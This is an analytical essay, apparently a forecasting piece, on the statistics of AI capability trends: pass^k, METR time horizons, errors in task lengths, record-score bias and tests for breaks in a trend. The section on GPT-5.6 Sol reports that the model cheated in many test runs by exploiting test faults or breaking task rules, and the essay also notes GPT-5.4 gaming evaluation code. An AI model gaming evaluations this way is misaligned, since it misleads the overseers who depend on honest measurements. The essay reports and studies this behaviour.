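If every task has a 90% success rate and the runs are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. It is higher if the failures cluster on the same tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and succeeds half the time at the other 20%. Its average is 90%, but pass^8 is 80%. If it always fails at 10% of the tasks and always succeeds at the rest, pass^8 is 90%. For a given average, pass^8 therefore lies between its value when all tasks are equally hard and the average.

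Where pass^8 falls between 43% and 90% shows what kind of failure is common. A value near the bottom points to random slips, which a second attempt or a check can often catch, while one near the top points to tasks the model can't do. METR's data look more like the top of the range, because repeated runs on the same task gave the same result in 83% of groups. On a suite like that, pass^k can't be far below the average success rate.

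Random slips make progress in pass^8 look uneven even when the underlying improvement is steady. The table assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that runs are independent.

| Success per run | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 97% | 78% |
| 99% | 92% |

Comparing average success rate and pass^8 in percentage points is misleading. Pass^8 gains only ten points as the average rises from 50% to 75%, but 35 points as it rises from 90% to 97%, so reliability seems to improve slowly in the first range and quickly in the second. A pass^8 of 50% requires a success rate of 91.7% per run, or odds of 11 to one. With a four-month doubling time, a model gets there about 16 months after its average reaches 50% if the slope is 0.87, and about 23 months after if the slope is 0.6.

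Consistency can also stay flat while the average rises. Suppose a model always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half, so its average and its pass^8 are both 50%. If its successor succeeds half the time at the tasks the first model always failed, the average rises to 75%, but pass^8 stays at about 50% because the successor can do many new tasks but none of them reliably. Some of Opus 4.6's gains on long tasks may have been of this kind.

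To tell this apart from the ordinary delay in the table, researchers need results for individual tasks across several model releases. They should also use the same number of runs each time and avoid simply raising each observed success rate to the power *k*. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, an unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes,

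C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For six successes in eight runs and *k* = 4, this gives 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, which makes the model look too consistent.

### Long tasks that need judgment

The models did poorly on METR's two judgment-heavy tasks in November 2026, which fits the common suspicion that AI improves faster where a program can check the answer. But results from a single date don't show whether models were improving on these tasks.

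OpenAI's interviews with its researchers allow a rough comparison of two models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said their main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

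These recollections come from a few people and cover only two months. They suggest movement in one area and none in two others, which is too little to show a trend. Researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review, though one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of AI agents on long professional tasks, on 2 November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, each with a time limit of eight hours. In the finance tasks, an agent must find the information it needs among thousands of files. The models used their makers' own agent software where possible.

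Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

These are low scores for models that had saturated several hard benchmarks, but they don't measure ability alone. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Astra comes first if the three fields where the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) are excluded. The tasks came from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies and so have a commercial interest in showing where models still need training.

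A model can also score low on long tasks while doing fairly well on each part. If a job succeeds only when ten independent parts all go right, a model that gets each part right 81% of the time completes about 12% of the jobs. Raising the 81% to 93% would lift the score to about 50%. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with ten parts of one job in place of ten attempts.

GDPx has no second edition yet, so it can't show slow growth. SemiAnalysis plans to update it every three to six months. If the best score follows METR's trend with a slope of 0.6, it should rise from 12% to about 20% in six months. If it rises as fast as scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, it would reach about 71%. A best score still close to 12% next May would be evidence of slow progress, if SemiAnalysis keeps the same tasks and the companies don't tighten their filters. This calculation doesn't work for law, because a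 score of zero gives no starting point.

METR has also tested whether agents keep making progress with a large budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget, including computing and labor costs, at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and humans are better value above it.

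METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR put the human work behind each further 1% improvement at about 16 hours, or $2,500, and called the figure very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

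Six models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

METR estimates that people would have needed 16 and 24 hours to make those gains, small as they look. Newer models therefore did the equivalent of two or three days' work on a task where older models achieved nothing. That progress isn't obviously slow, but a series that starts at zero has no doubling time, and we can't judge from one contest how agents do on research in general.

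### Computer use and driving

METR's July 2025 study of nine benchmarks and Tesla's driving data is the best comparison of growth rates across different kinds of work. METR found that horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

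Performance on computer use was much lower than in the other fields, but it was growing at a similar rate, at least up to the spring of 2025. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is equivalent to a 50-fold gap at a doubling time of four months.

The estimate is rough because METR had only an overall score for each model on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, so it had to assume the average slope from its original tasks. METR warns that this method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task in the benchmark. Inaccurate mouse clicks may also help explain the short horizons, since OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to them. But agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicks probably weren't the whole problem.

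Progress has been slower in driving, where the horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. At that rate it grows 2.3-fold in two years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. METR based the estimate on the time between failures, so it directly measures rare failures in real use. If the failure rate per minute is constant during a drive, the 80% and 99% horizons grow just as slowly.

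The main limitation is that this series follows only Tesla's product, whereas in the other fields METR kept only models that set a new record, whichever company made them. The slow improvement may therefore reflect Tesla's progress as much as progress in self-driving generally. The series also can't show that growth is stalling, since METR found that all the series, including this one, were consistent with exponential or slightly faster growth.

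The study probably leaves out many of the slowest fields. METR notes that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that researchers may choose fields where they expect progress soon. The study included hardly any fields with short horizons, so it couldn't show whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. The data also lacked most of the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

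## How much can one extreme result show?

A single extreme result on METR's chart can usually show that a new model is better than earlier ones, but not by how much. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours falls to 7 or 8 hours under several reasonable changes to the analysis. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated.

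### Why the newest point is the least certain

A model with a one-hour horizon fails many tasks in METR's suite, and these failures constrain its estimate. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, most of the failures have to come from the few tasks longer than that, none of which exceeds 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Opus 4.6's original estimate of 14.5 hours to about eight or 20 hours.

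METR calculates its error bars by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve each time, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the horizon estimates. The horizon drops if a sample omits the long tasks that the model solved, and it can become very long if the sample omits the ones that the model failed, because little is left to bring the curve down.

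| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 2.4 | 5.5 |

METR described the first of these models as on trend, and its error bars are the usual size, about a factor of two each way. For the two Claude models, the lower limit is only slightly further from the estimate, but the upper limit is much further. The suite provides decent evidence that Opus 4.6's horizon is at least five hours, but very little evidence about whether it is 12 hours or 40.

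Kwa explains in his note for METR that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the long tasks happen to be easy for AI, every strong model's horizon rises and the ratios between them change less. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models, but nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artifact.

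The logistic curve also fits the newest models poorly. Commenters on LessWrong noticed in METR's charts that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours, about half of those of four to 16 hours, and none of those above 16. The curve can't reproduce this pattern because it falls steadily with task length. The curve's 50% point is therefore a compromise between surprising failures on medium-length tasks and surprising successes on longer ones.

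A forecast can depend heavily on how a model would do on long tasks that were never tested. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does without writing out its reasoning first. On tasks with very short answers, the fitted horizon was 150 minutes, but the suite had too few long tasks to fit the curve reliably. When the analysis added ten imaginary benchmarks with lengths of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. Both fits used the same actual results, so the drop came entirely from the assumed zeros.

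### Taking Claude Opus 4.6 apart

In a note for METR, Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several ways. The values below for the cap and the other curves come from applying Barry's percentage reductions for recent models to the published horizon of 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None (after METR's March 2026 correction) | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task | 10 to 11 h |
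| Use another reasonable success curve | As low as about 8 h |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for length errors | 5 h 20 min |

Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public, and leaving those out changes most models' 50% time horizons by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, mainly because this removes its gains on four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 also succeeded in 83% of its attempts at another public task that Opus 4.5 had never solved, which involves finding the formula behind a set of data.

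Whether to leave these tasks out depends on why the model did well on them. If the tasks had leaked into its training data, the lower figure would be the right one. Anthropic denied training on them, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. If the gains are real, removing these tasks discards some of the best evidence about what the model can do. Even then, the 12-hour figure mostly reflects skill at optimizing something against a numerical score. For other kinds of software work, a figure closer to seven hours would be more appropriate.

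The choice of curve matters for Opus 4.6 because the data barely constrain the curve at long task lengths. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. For models with horizons in the middle of the suite's range, failures on long tasks keep the crossing point in place. The version that best predicted hidden tasks uses one slope for all models and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

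All of these values lie within METR's interval of five to 66 hours, so they are consistent with the published result. But the interval only accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, not for possible errors in the task lengths or the shape of the curve. Since nearly every alternative Barry tried gives a lower value, the true horizon is more likely to be below 12 hours than above.

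A value of seven or eight hours would also make Opus 4.6 an ordinary model. Opus 4.5 scored 5 hours 20 minutes on the same suite, and doubling every four months would raise that to about eight hours in ten weeks.

### Errors in the lengths of long tasks

METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. For each of the other 26, nobody had attempted the task or nobody had finished it, so a researcher estimated how long it would take, sometimes with an expert's help.

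Barry checked the accuracy of such estimates using tasks for which METR had made an estimate and later obtained successful human times. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could actually take four hours or 64.

Errors of this size don't cancel out among the longest tasks. Suppose ten tasks each take a person six hours, and a researcher estimates each one separately with typical errors. The highest of the ten estimates will usually be around 30 hours. Sorting the tasks by estimated length puts that six-hour task at the top of the list, and any model that solves it gets credit for a task of about 30 hours. The shortest tasks tend to be underestimated for the same reason, but they hardly affect a strong model's horizon.

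The simpler of Barry's two corrections lowers every task length above eight hours to exactly eight, which reduces recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some models' horizons still exceed eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that a few wildly exaggerated task lengths aren't responsible for the long horizons. The cap doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task labeled as six hours.

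The other correction is called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). Barry added random errors to the task lengths, created 200 altered datasets for each amount of error, and refitted the curve to each dataset. On average, adding more error lengthened the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6. Extending that relationship back to the point where the task lengths would contain no error gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% less than the published value.

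The method relies on extrapolating beyond any data, and Barry warns against taking its exact results too seriously. When he added about as much error as METR's data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. He couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Encouragingly, the correction brought the different curves closer together, and four of them gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes on the full suite. But they all use the same data and the same assumptions about the errors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

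The estimated task lengths could also be too short. Barry measured the accuracy of estimates on tasks that at least one person had finished. Some of the remaining tasks have no recorded human time because everyone who tried them failed, and researchers may have underestimated how long those take. This would make the strongest models' horizons too short. Random error pushes the longest estimates upwards, but nobody knows whether METR's researchers also have a consistent bias, or in which direction.

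An error in the newest model's result hardly affects the long-run trend, but it can change a short-run trend substantially. Kwa points out that METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. If the newest model's measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend includes one false doubling. Over six years with a doubling every seven months, that is one doubling out of about ten, and the corrected doubling time is just under eight months. Over one year with a doubling every four months, it is one out of three, and the corrected doubling time is six months. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 for this reason.

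### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon more than all of Barry's corrections combined changed Opus 4.6's. METR (2026) found cheating in a larger share of Sol's runs than in those of any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A run counts as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or breaks a task's rules instead of solving the task. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated Sol's horizon in two other ways.

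The last column of the table compares each value with a simple trend that starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubles every four months. That trend gives about 27 hours for late June, when METR published its report.

| Runs with detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Distance from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 1.3 doublings below |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 1.4 doublings above |
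| Counted as successes | Over 270 h | Not given | At least 3.3 doublings above |

Depending on the rule, the same model is evidence that progress has stalled, sped up, or exploded. Both of METR's intervals include 27 hours, so both results are consistent with steady growth. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, but the longest task in the suite takes only about 30 hours.

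None of the rules gives an unbiased answer. Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh for some of them. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. And if a model is more likely to cheat when it is stuck, the remaining runs will be the ones where it was doing well. All three values also depend on METR catching the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

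Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Plotting only that value gives a flat line from February to June. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The same problem had come up on a smaller scale a few months earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item labeled as AI-generated, gives the model's horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if the disputed runs count as successes. The two values differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

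METR judged Sol's abilities from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This approach is sensible for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't cite the conclusion as a sign that the trend has held, because METR assumed the trend in reaching it.

### Why record scores run high

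Forecasters usually look at the best model available at each date. This introduces a bias even if every measurement is fair, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

Suppose three companies release equally good models, each with a true horizon of ten hours. A test measures each of them at five, ten or 20 hours, with equal probability. Each measurement is unbiased on a logarithmic scale, since halving and doubling are equally likely. Of the 27 possible combinations of results, 19 include at least one score of 20 hours, and only one has all three models at five. The record, meaning the highest of the three scores, is therefore too high 70% of the time and too low 4% of the time. Its average on the same logarithmic scale is about 16 hours.

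A constant bias of this kind doesn't affect the growth rate. If every record is 1.6 times too high, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. The slope gets steeper if the measurements become noisier over time. If the test in the example could be wrong by a factor of four instead of two, the average record would be about 25 hours. If the errors grew this much during a year in which the true horizon doubled every four months, the record would appear to double every 3.3 months. METR's error bars have widened over time, particularly on the upper side, so some of the recent acceleration could come from this effect.

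The example exaggerates the bias because it treats all errors as independent. An error that raises every model's score equally doesn't help one model beat another. This can happen when all the leading models solve a long task whose length was overestimated. Only errors that differ between models can make one win by luck, and Kwa's point about comparisons implies that these are smaller. Testing more models increases the bias. With five equally good models instead of three, the record would be too high 87% of the time.

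A lucky record also makes the next model look disappointing. If a model with a true horizon of ten hours scores 20 hours, and its successor has a true horizon of 20 hours, the successor has a one-in-three chance of setting a new record in this example. The chart would show a jump followed by a plateau, even though ability had doubled as usual.

Choosing which result to discuss has a similar effect. The p-value of 0.006 that Kwa and colleagues found for o3 would be impressive for a model picked in advance. But if people look at 20 models and discuss the most surprising one, there's about an 11% chance that its p-value will be at least that low by luck, assuming the results are independent.

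### How far should one model move a forecast?

A forecaster who sees a surprising result has two estimates of the model's true horizon, the measured value and the one the trend predicted. The standard way to combine them is a weighted average of their logarithms,

log *h* = *w* log *h*_measured + (1 − *w*) log *h*_trend, with *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

Here *s* is how much true horizons usually vary around the trend, and *e* is the typical measurement error, both in doublings. A noisier measurement gets less weight.

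For Opus 4.6, the trend from Opus 4.5 predicts about eight hours and METR measured 12. The interval of five to 66 hours corresponds to a typical error of roughly one doubling. If true horizons usually stay within half a doubling of the trend, the measurement gets a weight of one fifth, and the combined estimate is 8.7 hours. With a typical error of a quarter of a doubling, it would be 11 hours. (This treats the error as symmetrical, which it isn't, so the numbers are only a guide.)

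Much of the disagreement about how to react to a surprising model comes from different choices of *s*, so two people can accept the same data and error bars and still update by different amounts. Someone who thinks AI progress comes in jumps will expect true horizons to stray further from the trend, and will choose a larger *s*. If *s* is a full doubling, the measurement gets half the weight and the estimate for Opus 4.6 rises to 9.8 hours.

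The effect on a forecast also depends on whether the forecaster changes only the starting point or the growth rate as well. Cotra had guessed a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, but raised her expectations after seeing Opus 4.6's 12-hour result. The table projects two possible horizons for Opus 4.6 from February to the end of December.

| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
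|---|---|---|
| 7.5 h | 22 h | 49 h |
| 12 h | 35 h | 78 h |

If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 7.5 hours, her original guess of 24 hours would have been about right at the slower rate but still much too low at the faster one. The rate matters more than one model's exact horizon, and one model's result is weak evidence about the rate. METR's estimates from before the March correction, 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, imply a doubling about every seven weeks, but two such uncertain points are a poor basis for extrapolation. Detecting a change in the rate requires a test on the whole series.

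A quick check is to drop the surprising model and recalculate. Calculated from only GPT-4 and one later model, as before, the doubling time is 4.5 months with Opus 4.6 as the endpoint and 5.1 months with Opus 4.5, a noticeable but not dramatic difference. Changing the tasks can matter just as much. When METR introduced its larger suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

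The new suite also made Opus 4.5 look less exceptional. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%, so Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5. This was predictable from other benchmarks. In December 2025, a LessWrong commenter used them to estimate that Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite should have been about 190 to 210 minutes instead of 289. That is 1.4 to 1.5 times GPT-5's horizon, close to the ratio on the new suite. A single match could be luck, and the commenter used an AI model for the estimate, but the check took little effort.

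Other benchmarks are most useful for checking an extreme result when they test different skills in a different way. If they reward the same kind of optimization as RE-Bench, Opus 4.6 could have the same advantage on them, and its scores could seem to be stronger confirmation than they are. Benchmarks that contain only short tasks can also miss real progress on long ones. Marcus's observation that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the trend on the ECI is therefore a reason for caution about its METR result, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong.

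Waiting for the next model is often the best check, and it rarely takes long. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 10 April and Mythos Preview on 8 May. GPT-5.4 had less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon under the standard rule, which made Opus 4.6 look like a lucky outlier. Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, which made Opus 4.6 look like an early sign of faster progress. Mythos Preview is better evidence because a forecaster needs to know what the best models can do, and a weaker model from another company doesn't lower that. A new result can show that the previous model had lucky runs, but because Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were tested on the same tasks, it can't reveal errors in the task lengths, which would inflate both results.

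Later models can also change how an earlier jump is interpreted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, argues that Mythos was not a one-time step up on the company's internal capability index, because newer internal models continue the faster climb. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. With only public models on the chart, a reader could still argue that progress apart from Mythos had continued at its old rate. People outside the company could not check this against the internal models until METR published its findings.

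## How is a break in the trend detected?

To check whether progress has sped up, analysts test whether two straight lines with different slopes fit the data much better than one. By this method, average benchmark scores have risen faster since 2024, and the scores of Anthropic's models have risen faster again since late 2025. The method is much worse at telling a sudden change from a gradual one. With only a year of data on each side of a change, it usually misses even a large one.

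### One line against two

The standard test comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. An analyst first picks a date at which the growth rate may have changed. They fit one line to all the models, then separate lines to the models before and after that date. For each version, they add up the squared distances between the models and the fitted lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two. The analyst therefore calculates whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce:

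F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)].

S₁ is the squared error with one line, S₂ is the squared error with two, and *n* is the number of models. The top of the fraction is the improvement per extra adjustable number, and the bottom is the ordinary scatter around the two lines. If the growth rate never changed, F is usually around 1.

Suppose there are 12 models, six on each side of the date, with S₁ = 3.1 and S₂ = 2.0 (in squared doublings of the time horizon). F is then 0.55/0.25, or 2.2. With 12 models, F has to exceed about 4.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this improvement is too small to show a break.

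A one-time jump can also produce a high F, even if growth doesn't speed up, because two lines with the same slope but different heights fit the data better than a single line. Forecasters care mostly about the slope, and can test the difference between the two slopes directly.

### Searching for the date

Chow's threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the results. Usually nobody knows the date in advance, so analysts try every date that leaves at least a few models on each side and keep the one with the highest F. Trying many dates makes a high F more likely to occur by chance. If the tests at ten dates were independent, at least one would find a break in an unbroken trend about 40% of the time. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above the 5% for a single test.

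A bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many artificial datasets, supplies a stricter threshold:

1. Fit one line to the real data and record how far each model lies from it.
2. Add these distances back to the line in random order. The resulting dataset has realistic scatter but no break.
3. Search all the dates in the artificial dataset and record the highest F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed.

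The real data show a significant break if their highest F is above that threshold. The threshold accounts for the analyst picking the date where the break looks strongest, because every artificial dataset goes through the same search as the real one.

Shuffling the distances assumes that they are unrelated from one model to the next. That's doubtful for models from the same family, which share training data and methods. Climate researchers have a similar problem, because warm months tend to follow warm months. To deal with it, Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, randomly flips the signs of the distances in blocks of ten months, which keeps neighboring months together. In simulations with errors related in this way, an estimate had to be 2.5 to 2.6 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual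 1.96.

AI trends need a further step because many charts include only models that set a record at release. An analyst would have to generate artificial scores for all the models, then pick the record holders again from each artificial data set. Otherwise the artificial data would lack the real records' bias towards lucky scores.

### A year of models is rarely enough

A test's power is its chance of detecting a change that really happened, and for trend breaks it is often low. Suppose an analyst has one year of data on each side of a known date, with six models in each year, evenly spaced from the first day to the last. The models scatter around the trend by half a doubling. The standard error of one slope is the scatter divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², where *t* is each model's date in years and t̄ is the average date. That sum is 0.7, so the standard error is 0.5/√0.7, or 0.60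 doublings a year. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is √2 times as large, or 0.85 doublings a year.

If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, growth rises from 1.7 doublings a year to 3. This would be a dramatic change for any forecast, but the difference of 1.3 is only 1.5 standard errors. The test would detect it about a third of the time at best. (The F of 2.2 calculated above is roughly what such a change would produce.)

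| Models on each side | Time on each side | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 year | 0.85 | 33% |
| 12 | 1 year | 0.65 | 51% |
| 6 | 2 years | 0.42 | 86% |
| 12 | 2 years | 0.33 | 98% |

Waiting for a longer record helps more than testing more models, because the precision of a slope depends mainly on how far apart in time the results are. All these figures assume that the analyst knew the date of the break. Searching for that date raises the threshold for detecting a break and further lowers the test's power.

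METR's original data were close to the first row. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that the early hint of faster growth in 2024 came from only six data points. The 143-day doubling time for those models is equivalent to 2.6 doublings a year, compared with 1.8 for the long-run trend. If the scatter was half a doubling, the difference was only about 1.3 standard errors. On that assumption, Kwa and colleagues were right to treat it cautiously, even though later models did improve faster.

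Weak tests also exaggerate the changes they detect. In the first row of the table, the true difference is 1.3 doublings a year, but an estimate has to be at least 1.7 to be significant. Every significant result would therefore overestimate the speed-up by almost 30% or more. A forecaster who sees only the significant results will expect too much acceleration.

### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues tested whether a combined capability score could reveal a sudden acceleration, such as one caused by AI automating AI research. They first tried their method on simulated data in which progress accelerated, using a doubling of the growth rate as their threshold. In the real data, they found a break in April 2024. The best models' scores rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.96 times as fast.

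That result of 1.96 is just short of the threshold of 2, but the difference is unimportant. A later slope only 0.015 higher, at 0.704, would have met the threshold. The uncertainty is much larger than 0.015, since even the paper's single slope for the whole period has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

The paper's formula for converting scores into time horizons gives doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months for the two slopes. Ho and colleagues used the single slope of 0.55 to project capabilities in October 2028. Using the later slope of 0.689 instead would make the projected time horizon 4.7 times as long.

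Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves instead of testing for a single break. The curves include a straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated this. A curve that bends to fit random scatter usually predicts badly, so the comparison penalizes unnecessary flexibility without a significance test.

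Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to other models. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

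Splitting models by type avoids having to search for a break date, although Epoch already knew how successful reasoning models had been when it chose the split. The split also suggests that reasoning models may have caused the break that Ho and colleagues found. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, but with so few record-setting models, the estimate could easily be wrong by several months.

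The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without any outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their training on such restricted conditions, but have focused on programming and mathematics, which dominate the other three measures. Another possible explanation is that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily go undetected.

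### Two measures of research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found a much sharper break in one measure of research judgment and no significant break in another, using the same experiments. It tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results in eight machine-learning tasks. The tested model plans the experiments and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them, so differences in programming skill have little effect. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor. Twenty-four human experts did the tasks under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

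The "compute multiplier" is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is two. The "performance multiplier" compares the expert's and the model's final scores, regardless of how long each took.

| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time afterwards |
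|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14 months | 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7–5.0) |
| Performance multiplier | 14.6 months | 14.6 months (no significant break, p = 0.12) |

The break in the compute multiplier is large enough to detect in a short series. Growth rose from 0.9 doublings a year to 4, and even the low end of the interval for the later rate is 2.4. For the performance multiplier, the p-value of 0.12 means steady growth would produce an apparent change this large about one time in eight. That's too often to claim a break, but it doesn't show that growth was steady.

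The two measures could also disagree because they use different scales. Suppose the expert's final score is 1, each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a model's score, and better models have the same curve at a higher level. A model that finishes at 1.1 would have matched the expert's final score in half the computing time, and one that finishes at 1.2 would have matched it in a quarter. Every extra 0.1 therefore doubles the compute multiplier.

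If the final score doubles every 14.6 months, the compute multiplier doubles two and a half times as the score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, then five times in the next 14.6 months as the score rises from 0.5 to 1. The compute multiplier accelerates even though the final score keeps doubling at the same rate. This change is less sharp than the one from 14 months to three, but it shows that an acceleration can depend on the choice of units.

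The compute multiplier could also show a false jump because its scale combines three others. Comparing a model directly with the experts only works if the model is near their level, so Jaffe and Sherburn use three references: GPT-4, Claude Opus 5 and the experts, whom they assign the release date of Opus 4.8. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then link the three scales. An error in one link would raise or lower a whole group of models together.

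The choice of measure strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of automated AI research, the probability that improving research judgment alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The compute multiplier was a reasonable choice because the forecast depends on how much further a given amount of computing goes. But they describe the result as a naive substitution, and it assumes that the recent rate continues.

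### Anthropic's models since October 2025

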